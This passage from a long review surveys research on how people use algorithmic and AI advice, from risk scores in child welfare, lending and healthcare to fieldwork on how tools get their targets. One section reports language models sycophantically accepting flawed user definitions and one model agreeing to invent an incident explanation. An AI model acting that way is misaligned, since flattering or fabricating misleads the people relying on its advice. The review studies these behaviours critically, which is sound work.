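The score made applicants look much safer, which by itself should have more than halved the chance of rejection. But people also became more likely to reject applicants at any given level of risk, and the two changes cancelled out. In the hotline's rule, this would be like lowering both *p* and the threshold (*F* + *W*)/*H*.

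These are fitted values for a typical participant and applicant. Across all the actual decisions, the rejection rate rose from 22.1 to 23.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper's best-known figure, an 8.3-point reduction in loans, comes from a simulation. It is the difference between a rejection rate of 23.2 per cent and the 14.9 per cent that Green and Chen would have expected if the score had changed only the estimates. So applicants missed out on loans that better predictions could have brought them, but they did not clearly receive fewer loans than before.

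Part of this may have a simpler explanation. The people making estimates saw a percentage, had to give one themselves and could earn up to a dollar for accuracy, so they had good reason to copy the score. The deciders could ignore it. If many did, they still thought the applicants were fairly risky, and they were less strict than the model implies. They can't all have ignored the score, because rejection rates for individual applicants moved with the estimates, though by much less than one for one. Green and Chen report that their data rule out a different explanation, that the score merely made people more confident in their estimates.

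In the pretrial setting, the score hardly changed the average estimate of risk, which fell from 40.6 to 38.9 per cent, but decisions came to depend more on risk. A ten-point rise in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. With the score, a defendant with a perceived risk of 30 per cent became 6.3 points less likely to be detained, and one at 60 per cent became 8.7 points more likely. Some of this change could come from the use of averages, because people's private estimates probably vary more without a score, which would make their decisions look less closely tied to the average estimate.

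Detention fell overall from 44.5 to 42.1 per cent, but the gap between Black and white defendants grew from 8.8 to 10.4 points. In the simulation, the change in weighting alone lowered detention by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 points for white defendants, which widened the gap by 1.9 points. Whether these changes are an improvement depends on how one weighs less detention against a smaller gap, which can't be determined from the experiment.

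Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who had seen the score gave risk more weight in their decisions but expressed less support for doing so than those who hadn't. If officials react the same way, an agency could change its policy just by displaying a number, and a survey of its staff would not reveal it. The participants were not officials, however. Green and Chen cite research in which judges and financial professionals showed many of the same biases as laypeople, but a judge who has set bail for years may have firmer views about how much risk to accept.

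### Fairness and the company's interests

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI programmed to be fair, and others from a generic AI that discriminated. The team's conference paper on the experiment reports that participants were equally likely to follow either one. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but not nationality bias.

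People followed the advice in about 55 per cent of cases, but they would have made many of the same choices without it. This may explain why an early summary from the EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit behind the study, said the professionals had "largely ignored" the AI. Early accounts also emphasised that people endorsed advice that matched their own discriminatory preferences. The more cautious finding in the conference paper is that people's choices reflected their preferences about as much with the AI as without it. This suggests that the AI neither reduced nor increased the influence of those preferences.

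The researchers followed the experiment with interviews and workshops. Participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the interviews pointed to a need for guidance on when to override the AI. What people say afterwards may not be what drove their choices, but their answers suggest a problem with relying on a person to catch a discriminatory recommendation. A recruiter may see that the advice is unfair and still follow it because she thinks the company wants someone who will fit in with the existing team. Her employer has probably told her both to be fair and to hire people who will fit in, without saying which comes first, and training her to spot bias would do little to resolve that conflict.

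### Giving a machine a vague goal

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature in 2025, Köbis and colleagues studied people who handed a whole task to a machine. Participants could earn more by reporting higher die rolls than they had seen. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it. Some of those who delegated wrote an explicit rule for what the machine should report for each roll, and others only set a goal by choosing a point on a scale between accuracy and profit.

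Cheating was far more common among people who set a goal than among those who wrote rules, and least common among people who reported the rolls themselves. A likely reason is that a rule such as "report a six when the die shows a two" is plainly an instruction to lie, while someone who moves a dial towards profit can get the same result without spelling out the lie. The participants knew what an honest report was, so they chose to leave their goal vague.

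These participants delegated the task instead of receiving advice. They gave the machine instructions in advance and weren't asked to approve each report. The hotline worker sees every call and makes the formal decision, so the experiment doesn't show that she would behave in this way. It applies better to the manager who orders the tool. He may ask a vendor to "reduce unnecessary investigations" without saying how many injured children he would accept in exchange. If the vendor then chooses a threshold of 20 per cent, the manager can say he never asked for it.

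### Language models as advisers

A risk score at least has a fixed target variable. A manager can give a language model a problem with no clear aim at all and get a fluent recommendation back. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested what happens when the problem is deliberately unclear. They wrote 30 business scenarios and put three kinds of ambiguity into each, from a list of four:

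- Contextual uncertainty means that information about the situation or the future is missing.
- Definition imprecision means that a term such as "efficient" has no measure attached.
- Knowledge inconsistency means that stated aims, rules or practices conflict.
- Linguistic imprecision means that a sentence can be read in more than one way.

Only knowledge inconsistency clearly covers conflicting goals, though a vague term can also hide a disagreement about aims.

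Four models had to identify which three of four kinds of ambiguity each scenario contained. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95.6 per cent of its answers right, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 92.2, GPT-5.1 87.8 and DeepSeek 3.2 Chat 83.3. These scores overstate the models' ability, because choosing three kinds at random would get 75 per cent. Gemini correctly identified the absent kind in 26 scenarios and DeepSeek in 15, while guessing would give seven or eight. The models had also been told that every scenario was ambiguous, so the test doesn't show whether they would detect an unclear goal without a prompt to look for one.

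Gemini also wrote clarifying questions, which three management academics answered. The researchers used the answers to write two more versions of each scenario, one with a single ambiguity left and one with none. Gemini then gave a recommendation for each of the three versions, and Claude scored each recommendation from 1 to 5. Once the academics had answered all the questions, the average score for following the task's constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53. Scores for the quality of the justification and for whether an experienced executive would agree also rose significantly. Part of the gain in following constraints is almost automatic, because a model can more easily follow a constraint that has been stated.

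Actionability scores, which measured how clear and ready to implement the advice looked, did not change significantly. A manager therefore couldn't tell from how practical the plan sounded whether it was based on information about her goal or on a guess.

Claude's scores need some caution. Sixteen practising managers rated ten of the recommendations, and their average ratings ranked the ten in roughly the same order as Claude's scores (correlation 0.72). But the managers gave higher ratings, averaging 4.58 against Claude's 3.53, and they hardly agreed with each other (the average correlation between two managers was 0.16). Their ratings were bunched near the top of the scale, which makes a low correlation more likely. They may also have had different ideas of good advice, in which case Claude's agreement with their average hides a disagreement about goals.

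In one scenario, a company wants to launch an AI companion. Its founding principles ban features that make users psychologically dependent, but a new investor wants as many people as possible to use the companion every day. Given this conflict, Gemini ranked the company's principles above the investor's demand and recommended usage limits and warnings. The expert who answered the clarifying question also put users' long-term health first. Gemini again recommended usage limits, but this time a person had made the ranking. If the expert had sided with the investor, the recommendation might have changed too.

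Gemini also asked how a forthcoming AI safety summit would turn out, and in the rewritten scenario the company had "intelligence" that strict rules were coming. A real manager usually can't know this. She may be entitled to rank two aims, but if the model asks her to settle an unknown fact, she may guess, and the model will then treat her guess as information. It would be better for the model to give advice for both outcomes.

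### Agreeing with whoever asks

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested for it by adding a bad instruction to three of the clarified scenarios. The first defined "broad market adoption" for a product aimed at global loneliness as 100 users in the first month. Claude objected, and the other three models accepted the definition. The second was to move half of the existing bottle customers to tubes without losing any bottle sales. Claude and Gemini challenged this, GPT noted the problem but tried to work around it, and DeepSeek accepted it. The third was to invent an explanation of an incident to meet a customer's deadline. Every model except DeepSeek refused.

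The experiment used one prompt for each kind of flaw, so its results can't support a ranking of the models, and the vendors have since released newer ones. The bottle instruction is also more feasible than the researchers claim, because a company could replace the lost bottle customers with new ones, so GPT's attempt to rescue the plan may have been reasonable.

The definition of success as 100 users, which most models accepted, is the most relevant to ambiguous goals because the model can check it only against other statements about what the company wants. If the hotline manager with a 5 per cent threshold and the colleague with a 20 per cent threshold each asked a sycophantic model to draft a screening policy, each would get a well-argued document in favour of their own view. Both documents could be free of false statements and so pass a test of accuracy. But the two managers might come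 to the next meeting more certain of their own views and still disagree as much as before.

### What a model will not recommend

A model can also be too firm in its recommendations. Before release, vendors give models alignment training to steer them towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. *Behavioural feasible set* examines how this training limits what a model will recommend. The experiment used 20 business dilemmas, each offering a company one option in line with the vendors' published values and another that served the company's own interests. In one, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. It can stop production to find the source, or carry on and monitor the levels.

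In the experiment, four models made a recommendation, first in response to neutral wording and then with added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. Each model answered each version 50 times. A model counted as reversing if it usually chose the option in line with the vendors' values under neutral wording but did so less than half the time under pressure.

| Model | Scenarios where it favoured the vendors' values | Reversals under pressure |
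|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The paper treats a vendor's training as a budget for how far a model's behaviour can move from its neutral position. It measures the distance with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If a model normally picks its favoured option with probability *q*, the budget needed to bring it to an even split is

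½ ln[1/(4*q*(1 − *q*))].

This is about 0.51 when *q* is 90 per cent and 1.61 when it is 99 per cent, so the last few points of certainty make a reversal much harder. But nobody outside the vendor can observe the budget, and the formula depends only on *q*, so in practice it formalises the idea that a strong leaning is hard to overturn.

The Llama comparison is the best evidence on training because the two versions share the same architecture, but the difference between them is smaller than a fall from 67 to 9 per cent suggests. In the ten scenarios that counted for the untrained version, it chose the favoured option only 58 per cent of the time, which is close to an even split. Pressure lowered that figure by 15 points on average, compared with about 10 points for the trained version, which started at 92 per cent. The trained version reversed less often mostly because it started much further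 from an even split. Some of the untrained version's flexibility may have been a lack of consistent preference.

The vendors' models also differed in the subjects on which they would reverse a recommendation. When the dilemma involved harm to third parties, GPT reversed in 78 per cent of cases and Claude in 11 per cent. Neither ever reversed on physical safety or honesty. Many people would want an adviser to keep recommending that the food company stop production, however bad its finances. But a company may not know which of its trade-offs the vendor has already settled, or that another vendor's model would have left them open.

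In a further test, the two Llama versions ranked five groups in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. The untrained version put shareholders first in 69 per cent of its answers and customers first in 8 per cent. After training, the figures were 28 and 42 per cent. Training hardly changed how unequal the groups' average weights were, so it shifted the model's preference from shareholders towards customers without making it more balanced. These percentages apply to one small and fairly old model, but an agency that installs a current model will also get some ranking of aims, which the manual is unlikely to describe.

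### Asking, stating an assumption or choosing silently

Suppose the hotline worker asks a language model whether to send an investigator to the call with a 12 per cent risk. The answer depends on how much risk justifies sending one, and the agency has never set that threshold.

The model might apply a threshold without stating it and recommend closing the call because the risk is low. The worker can check the description of the bruise and the absences, but not the judgement that 12 per cent is low, because the model presents that judgement as part of the description. If she closes the call, the case file will contain a reason that sounds factual, and the manager with the 5 per cent threshold won't see that the recommendation depended on a choice about priorities.

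The tool might instead state its assumption, for instance that it used a threshold of 20 per cent and would recommend an investigation at 10 per cent. The worker can read this in a few seconds, and it leaves a record that a supervisor could find later. But she can skip it, and probably will when the queue is long. The experiment on managerial advice compared unanswered questions with answered ones, so it doesn't show how effective stated assumptions are.

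The model might also return a question about what level of risk justifies an investigation. Only this response keeps her from going ahead without noticing the gap, but she doesn't know the answer. She can invent a number or ask whichever manager is on duty. The experts in the experiment didn't have this problem, because each could settle a conflict by writing an answer. In an agency that hasn't ranked its aims, a clarifying question may leave the choice to whoever happens to be there, as in the garbage can model of decision-making.

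Jain's *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026) proposes that people and models agree on premises before they discuss recommendations. A premise might be a goal, a belief about cause and effect, or a rule about what counts as enough evidence. The system would record each premise as draft, contested, committed or rejected. It would block an important action until the expert either committed to every premise the action depends on or overrode the block and accepted a recorded risk.

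In Jain's example, a physics teacher wants a student to understand Newton's third law and sets a target of 80 per cent on practice questions. The student scores 85 per cent but can't explain the law or apply it to swimming. An ordinary assistant might produce harder questions. Jain's assistant would point out that the decision to move on depends on the contested premise that a good score shows understanding. It would also suggest a short test in which the student explains the law. The score is a target variable that has drifted from the teacher's goal, and the assistant prompts her to consider the difference before she acts.

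Because questions take time, Jain's rule is that the assistant should ask only when the answer could change its action and is worth the time spent asking. At the hotline, a call with a risk of 3 per cent falls below both managers' thresholds and one of 40 per cent lies above both, so the assistant need not ask about either. It should ask about the call at 12 per cent, which falls between the thresholds. If 40 calls in every 100 fell in this disputed range, as in the invented test of the two answer keys, asking every time would take too long. Jain's system would keep the answer, so the agency would have to settle the threshold only once and could see later who had set it and why.

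No experiment has tested this proposal's predictions of faster decisions and better-judged trust. It works best for one expert who has the authority to decide, such as the teacher. Jain lists irreconcilable conflicts between stakeholders as an open question. At the hotline, the threshold could stay in dispute for years while calls keep arriving, and staff would then routinely override the block. The log would at least record how often they acted without an agreed goal.

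### When a default helps

One objection is that all this is too demanding, because organisations have to act before they agree, and a tool that supplies a missing goal lets them do so. This objection is strong at the hotline, where, without a default, whether an investigator visits the six-year-old depends on who answers the phone. A common threshold of 10 per cent would treat similar children alike, even if nobody could prove that 10 was the right number. It would also give the managers something specific to argue about, and they might discover from the results what they care about, as March suggested.

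Leaving a goal vague can also prevent conflict, as it does among legislators. Ozturk Birim and colleagues acknowledge management research that treats ambiguity as an asset. Using a model that requires a definite answer could cause a conflict that the agency had sensibly avoided.

A default helps most when people mainly need to do the same thing, when they can easily reverse a bad choice, or when no one with a stake in the decision would much mind which option the tool picked. The format of a case summary is one example. A default can also serve as a temporary settlement in a serious dispute, as long as the people who disagree know about it and agree when to review it, and someone has the authority to change it.

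A default becomes a problem when it favours one side of an unresolved dispute and the other side doesn't find out, as with the vendor's triage gate. Suppose the 40 disputed calls carry an average 12 per cent risk that a child will be seriously harmed within two years. If the vendor's threshold is 20, the agency closes all 40 calls, and about five children will be seriously harmed. If the threshold is 5, the agency investigates all 40 and, if investigations always work, prevents those injuries. Both managers can accept the software without complaint if its settings page says only "standard sensitivity".

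The results may not reveal the choice either. The agency will see the injuries, but injuries also happen under good policies, and the families spared an investigation will never know that a threshold spared them. A simple check before installation would be to tell each manager what the default does to those 40 calls and ask whether she objects. If any of them does, the default is deciding something that at least one manager cares about.

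Managers may not want to run that check. *Behavioural feasible set* suggests that organisations will prefer to hand over the decisions they disagree about most, because a tool that rules out some options turns a political negotiation into a technical result. The tool then breaks ties that would otherwise fall to someone in authority. The paper adds that an organisation could gradually lose its ability to settle such conflicts and come to depend on the vendor's priorities. It offers no data on this, but the idea gives a reason to expect hidden defaults especially in contested decisions, because a tool that openly left the choice to managers would bring back the argument they bought it to avoid.

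## Fieldwork: how tools get their targets and how staff use them

The hotline's score predicts serious harm within two years, and its vendor set a threshold of 20 per cent. Researchers supply the target and threshold in an experiment, but in an organisation someone has to create them from the available records. Researchers who have watched people do this describe a process far less deliberate than one would expect from the finished software.

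### From an aim to a number

A vague aim becomes a number on a screen in roughly four steps. Suppose the hotline agency wants software that helps keep children safe.

1. The developers look at what data they have. The agency's files record calls, visits, court orders and removals from home, but not an injury that nobody reported. A target that looks two years ahead also needs calls that are at least two years old, so the agency's most recent practice is missing.
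2. They choose a proxy, meaning a recorded event that can stand for harm, such as a hospital admission. A child whose parents avoid hospitals then counts as unharmed.
3. Someone sets a threshold, because a probability doesn't say what to do.
4. Someone designs the display. If every call below 20 per cent appears in green, the worker can't tell a risk of 1 per cent from one of 19.

All of this looks like technical work, and a manager could approve each step without noticing that the agency had just ranked its aims.

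*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a research agenda on fairness at each stage of building a model, notes that setting a target also involves deciding which inputs are acceptable and which cases the model covers. It also describes a simple check on whether the target predicts related outcomes. For example, the agency could test whether children with hospital admissions also appear more often in police reports. Like an audit, this could show that a measure of injury is poor, but it could not settle the agency's priorities.

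### A car-finance team changes its question

Passi and Barocas (2019) give the most detailed account of these steps in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. In 2017, one of them spent six months as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media company, conducting more than 50 interviews and writing more than 400 pages of notes. The paper changes all the names.

CarCorp, one of the company's subsidiaries, sells car dealers "leads", which are the details of people who need finance but have poor or short credit histories. A manager wanted to use data science to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

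CarCorp's staff had different ideas of what made a good lead. Some looked at the person's salary, while others asked whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and took this to mean that the dealer could finance the person. Since dealers had different approval rules, the task became matching each lead to the dealer most likely to approve it. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads that year, but it knew little about which ones dealers had approved, because few dealers had much reason to tell it.

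The team then used data it already had. For about a tenth of the leads, suppliers had given a credit score as a range, such as 476–525. The law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent, so the team tried to predict the ranges for everyone else. But suppliers had divided the scale at different points. While a data scientist was reconciling the ranges, the business analysts proposed a simpler target. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of approval, so the model only had to predict whether a person's score was above or below 500.

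Too many people fell between 476 and 525, on either side of that line, and the models did little better than chance. Free tax data by postcode didn't help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but the data scientist couldn't tell whether it would be useful without buying it. Two months later, the company halted the project.

By then, a credit range stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for the chance of getting finance, which stood in for quality. Each substitution was a sensible response to an immediate problem, but together they changed what would happen to people. CarCorp would have used the matching version to send the details of someone with a credit score of 480 to whichever dealer had financed people like her, but with the threshold version it might not have sent them to any dealer.

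It isn't obvious which version is fairer. Matching gives more people a chance of a loan, but it also repeats dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. With a threshold, dealers might consider people they would otherwise have passed over. Passi and Barocas found that the team never openly debated such questions. The available data, the cost of more data and the type of prediction task shaped the target far more than anyone's ethical views did.

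The project stopped because the model couldn't predict its target, not because anyone had decided that the target was wrong. If credit scores had been easier to predict, the team would presumably have finished the tool, with quality defined as a score above 500. When a business analyst later explained the failure, he talked about how hard it was to separate different kinds of bad credit, and no longer about how hard it was to define a good lead.

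Accuracy tests can miss a bad target. Passi and Barocas give the example of police data that use arrests to stand for crime. If officers arrest one group more readily than another, the training and test records contain the same error, so the model can pass the test and still be wrong about crime.

No dealer ever used CarCorp's model, so the study is evidence of how targets form but not of their effects. Passi and Barocas chose this project because the changes in its question were unusually easy to see, although they saw similar dynamics in several others.

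### Cost in place of need

The healthcare algorithm that Jemielniak and Przegalinska disagreed about reached users. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They didn't watch people at work, but they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, which outsiders rarely get for a commercial product.

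The hospital ran a programme that gave patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Ideally, it would have enrolled the patients who would benefit most, but benefit is hard to predict, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will. The algorithm's manufacturer used a patient's total medical spending, which insurers already record, to represent need. The hospital chose to automatically identify patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and to ask the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

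Judged by its own target, the score was fair. A score *R* is well calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome *Y*, whichever group they belong to:

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white].

Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs, but Black patients were sicker. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and care for white patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, so a score that predicted cost accurately understated how ill Black patients were relative to white patients.

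To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This is the paper's best-known result, but a hospital that only changed the target should expect a smaller effect. When the researchers trained their own models, the top group was 14.1 per cent Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7 per cent Black when it predicted chronic conditions. The simulation probably produced a larger increase because it used patients' actual illnesses, which are not available when a model makes its predictions.

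The doctors who received the referrals could have corrected some of the disparity, since they saw information from each patient's records. Obermeyer and colleagues compared their decisions with four simulated ways of filling the same number of places:

| How patients enter the programme | Share who are Black |
|---|---|
| Doctors' actual decisions | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
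| Most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions overall | 29.2% |

The paper concludes that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even that overstates the evidence, because the difference between 19.2 and 18.3 per cent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83). Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as those about which practice a patient attended, so the doctors may not be responsible for all of the shortfall. But the doctors apparently did little to undo a choice that somebody had made long before they saw the score.

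Cost was a defensible target, partly because the programme was supposed to save money as well as help sick people. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest a third target, the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, because programmes like this mainly work by preventing crises. Przegalinska's remedy of choosing better proxies therefore depends on somebody first saying what the programme is for.

A developer who tested the models only on cost would have seen a conflict between accuracy and fairness. The patients whom the cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5 per cent of all costs, compared with 12.1 per cent for the chronic-conditions model. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, argues that a trade-off between two measured properties of a model need not be a conflict between the values they represent, partly because the target may be a poor measure of what people care about.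 If the programme exists for the sickest patients, the chronic-conditions model is less accurate only in predicting cost, which doesn't matter much for that purpose.

### Developers and hiring experts

Choosing a tool's target also involves deciding whose knowledge to use. *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, a 2021 ethnography by van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, follows developers over two years as they built a machine-learning system to help a large international organisation hire people. The developers wanted to identify good candidates from the data, without relying on hiring experts. But they alternated between excluding and including the experts' knowledge, and eventually settled on a practice that combined it with machine learning.

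An employer that wants "good" sales staff has to define "good" for the software. Passi and Barocas point out that sales figures are tempting because the employer can easily track them, while a pleasant manner is hard to specify or measure. Data alone might therefore not be enough, and someone who knows the job has to say what the figures leave out.

The hiring study is more encouraging than the CarCorp case. Working closely with the technology made both the developers and the experts reflect on how they knew what they claimed to know. This roughly fits Przegalinska's expectation that building a tool can make people question their standards. But it took two years, and the experts were there to object, unlike the people CarCorp might have stopped sending to dealers.

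### Three radiology departments

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied how 40 radiologists in three departments of a US teaching hospital used the output of AI tools. Over ten months in 2019, they documented more than 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. One department looked for breast cancer, another for lung cancer, and the third estimated children's bone age. In all three, the tool's output often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came with no explanation.

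Only the lung radiologists regularly worked the tool's output into their diagnoses. Those in the other two departments mostly ignored it or accepted it without much thought. The three tools were similar in design and reported performance, senior and junior radiologists used them in similar ways, and attitudes to AI were similar across the departments. Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to "AI interrogation practices", ways of checking a tool's claim against one's own knowledge.

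The lung tool drew circles on a CT scan around possible nodules, which are small spots that may be cancerous. A radiologist could zoom in on a circle, scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier scans. The tool marked three places that one doctor had not flagged. He examined them, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. A colleague recognised two unexpected marks as normal parts of the bones.

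The radiologists had little time for these checks, so they also needed a reason to make them. Nodules can be hidden behind ribs or look like blood vessels, and the radiologists worried about missing them. One said the tool was worth the extra time because he knew his own limitations.

The type of image may matter as much as these habits. A CT scan lets a radiologist examine the same tissue in many ways, and Lebovitz and colleagues noticed that the departments' images differed in how much analysis they allowed. If this is the main cause, telling the other departments to question their tools harder would achieve little, because their images would give them less to check the tools against. The hotline worker has a similar problem, because her score of 12 per cent doesn't point to anything in the case that she could look at again.

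The study covered only three departments in one hospital, so we can't separate the effects of the image, the disease, the tool and local habits. It tested whether the tool influenced the lung radiologists' diagnoses, but not whether those diagnoses became more accurate. The radiologists broadly agreed that their aim was to find cancer without alarming healthy patients, and their difficulty was judging the evidence rather than choosing between aims.

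Radiology has changed since 2019. Knowable Magazine reports that AI now matches or exceeds physicians' performance, while the number of radiologists keeps growing. Some researchers now doubt that it is worth having both AI and a radiologist judge every case. In a 2025 editorial, the physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar called for separate roles for AI and radiologists, according to *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a 2025 press release from the Radiological Society of North America. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a 2026 review, also recommends clearly defined roles over an unstructured merging of judgements. Separate roles would spare radiologists much of the checking, but someone would still have to set a threshold in the rule that sorts the cases.

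### Police officers who edited the predictions

People who explain a tool's output to others can end up changing it. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva studied the Dutch police for 31 months as the force introduced an algorithm to predict crime. Their 2022 article, *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, describes intelligence officers whose job was to translate the predictions for police managers. The officers at first passed the predictions on, later interpreted them, and then began to select among them. Because they couldn't find out how the algorithm had reached a prediction, they eventually replaced its predictions with their own judgements.

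The officers may well have improved the advice, because they knew things about local crime that were not in the model. But their involvement made supervision harder, because managers were receiving advice under the algorithm's name that was partly the officers' work. An audit of the algorithm would have missed the officers' influence, and anyone reading their job description would have thought they only passed the advice on. They had also gained some say in which crimes the force should prioritize, though it's doubtful that anyone meant to give them that authority.

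These were overrides in the sense used for the hotline, but they would not appear in any log. Unlike a manager who knowingly rejected a recommendation, one who accepted an edited recommendation would think she was following the tool.

### A score about a different question

Kawakami and colleagues (*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, 2022) interviewed and observed staff at a child-protection agency who used a risk score to decide which reports to investigate. The workers had to judge whether a child was safe now, but the score predicted the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The workers knew about this mismatch, and it affected how much they relied on the score. They also used case details that the model lacked, and felt pressure from the organisation about how they used the tool.

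Two invented calls show why the difference matters. In the first, a family has a long record of neglect, but the child is staying with a grandmother and is safe tonight. In the second, a family with no record has left a toddler alone in a flat. A good two-year prediction might rank the first family far above the second, but a good worker would still send someone to the second family first. If she then closes the first call, the log will record an override, even though she was judging immediate danger rather than risk over two years.

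More accurate predictions of removal would not fix this mismatch. The agency could ask for a second score for immediate danger, but it would then have to say how workers should weigh the two scores. It could also tell workers that they are responsible for long-term risk too. Either option would require a decision about goals, which the agency could make without any software. The mismatch suggests that nobody had clearly made that decision.

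Removal is also an odd stand-in for harm, because the agency itself helps cause removals. If workers investigate some families more readily, they will find more reasons to remove those families' children, and the records will seem to confirm that those families were riskier. Using arrests to measure crime has the same problem.

### What 13 practitioners said

Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 social workers and other children's services staff at four sites in the US and UK about how they used such tools. Each interview lasted about an hour, and she asked them to talk through three realistic cases. Two of the sites weren't yet using their tool in everyday work, so the answers there were informed guesses.

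Snow adapted Simon's word "satisficing" into "artificing", her term for combining a tool with one's own judgement. Nine of the 13 did this, five ignored the tool and one deferred to it, with two people counted in two categories. Some practitioners used the tool to decide which cases to look at first, and others used it as a second opinion. One said that after years in the job she had become too tolerant of neglect, and the tool made her reflect.

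Snow's definition probably makes combination look more common than it is. She counted people as combining if they were willing to reconsider a decision because of the tool, so someone who did this once in fifty cases would qualify. She defined deference much more strictly, as relying on the tool entirely.

The one practitioner who deferred said that warning flags wouldn't guide her decision. But when Snow described a child with five flags whom the practitioner already knew and had no worries about, the practitioner said she would investigate at once. Snow suspects this was caution more than deference, and notes that nobody described closing a case against their own judgement because the score was low. In the hotline's terms, these practitioners gave a missed injury much more weight than an unnecessary visit, and a high score gave them a reason to investigate when they already leaned towards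 doing so.

Snow also found bias in seven of the nine practitioners who combined the tool with their own judgement, but some of her examples are debatable. In one case, the tool rated a boy as low risk apart from his poor school attendance. Snow told the practitioners that staff had closed an almost identical case a week earlier and the child had turned out to be suffering abuse. Several said they would now be more careful. Snow classed this mainly as recall bias, although she admitted that they might have been learning from evidence. Others were cautious because they thought poor attendance was a warning sign, which she classed as confirmation bias. One of them, a domestic abuse specialist, said attendance was a known factor, and classing her caution as bias assumes that the tool had given attendance the right weight.

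People who combined the tool's advice with their own judgement differed in five ways from those who ignored it. They understood the tool better, accepted that human judgement has limits, saw value in the tool, had been able to suggest changes to it, and found that it usually agreed with them. Snow notes that agreement isn't a good reason to trust a tool. Trusting it for that reason resembles the selective adherence that the Dutch experiments looked for.

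The chance to suggest changes mattered for one tool whose data were often out of date. One practitioner went to a school to discuss a child the tool had flagged as high risk and learned that the child had died. She felt that managers did not listen to her complaints, and she ignored the tool. Another practitioner used the tool to choose priority cases, then gave partner organisations two weeks to send fresh information. She was taking part in a pilot to improve the data and was happy to keep using the tool.

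These conditions may be results as well as causes. Someone who ignores a tool has little reason to learn how it works. Training didn't seem to explain the difference, since people with the same training understood the same tool very differently.

### Who lets the researchers in

Deference was rare in Snow's interviews, which is hard to reconcile with the cockpit experiment, where students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions. The tasks were very different, but so were the methods. Interviewees can't report mistakes they haven't noticed. One of Snow's interviewees also said that managers had told staff not to base decisions solely on the tool, so admitting to deference would have meant admitting to breaking a rule. The tools' designers arranged the interviews and may have chosen sites where things were going fairly well. Many British councils were also reluctant to take part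 because of press criticism.

Watching people at work avoids some of these problems. Lebovitz and colleagues saw that radiologists often ignored a tool's results after opening them, which a survey question about use might have missed. But people may behave more carefully when observed, and organisations still decide which researchers to admit. The car-finance study depended on one researcher becoming an employee, who could then attend ordinary meetings but may also have come to see what had gone wrong as a data scientist would.

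The larger difficulty is that the fieldwork covers only one company, one hospital, one police force, one hiring project and a handful of child-protection offices. These cases can show what is possible and suggest why it happens, but they are too few to estimate what share of targets change the way CarCorp's did, or how often staff quietly edit a tool's output.

### How well the garbage can model fits

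Parts of the CarCorp case closely resemble the garbage can model. The company had the credit ranges before it had a problem to solve with them. An analyst described them as "never realistic", but they were available because the company had paid for them. The rule about 500 came from the business side while a data scientist was busy with something else, and it changed what the project was about. Developers in the hiring study also had a method before anyone had decided what the software should look for. Joshi and Chakraborty's bank fieldwork describes data scientists who worked in much the same way.

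Who took part also mattered. The Dutch police predictions meant something different once intelligence officers acted as intermediaries between the algorithm and the managers. At CarCorp, only the dealers knew why they approved a loan, but they were mostly absent from the project. If a few had joined, the team might have kept its earlier and arguably better question.

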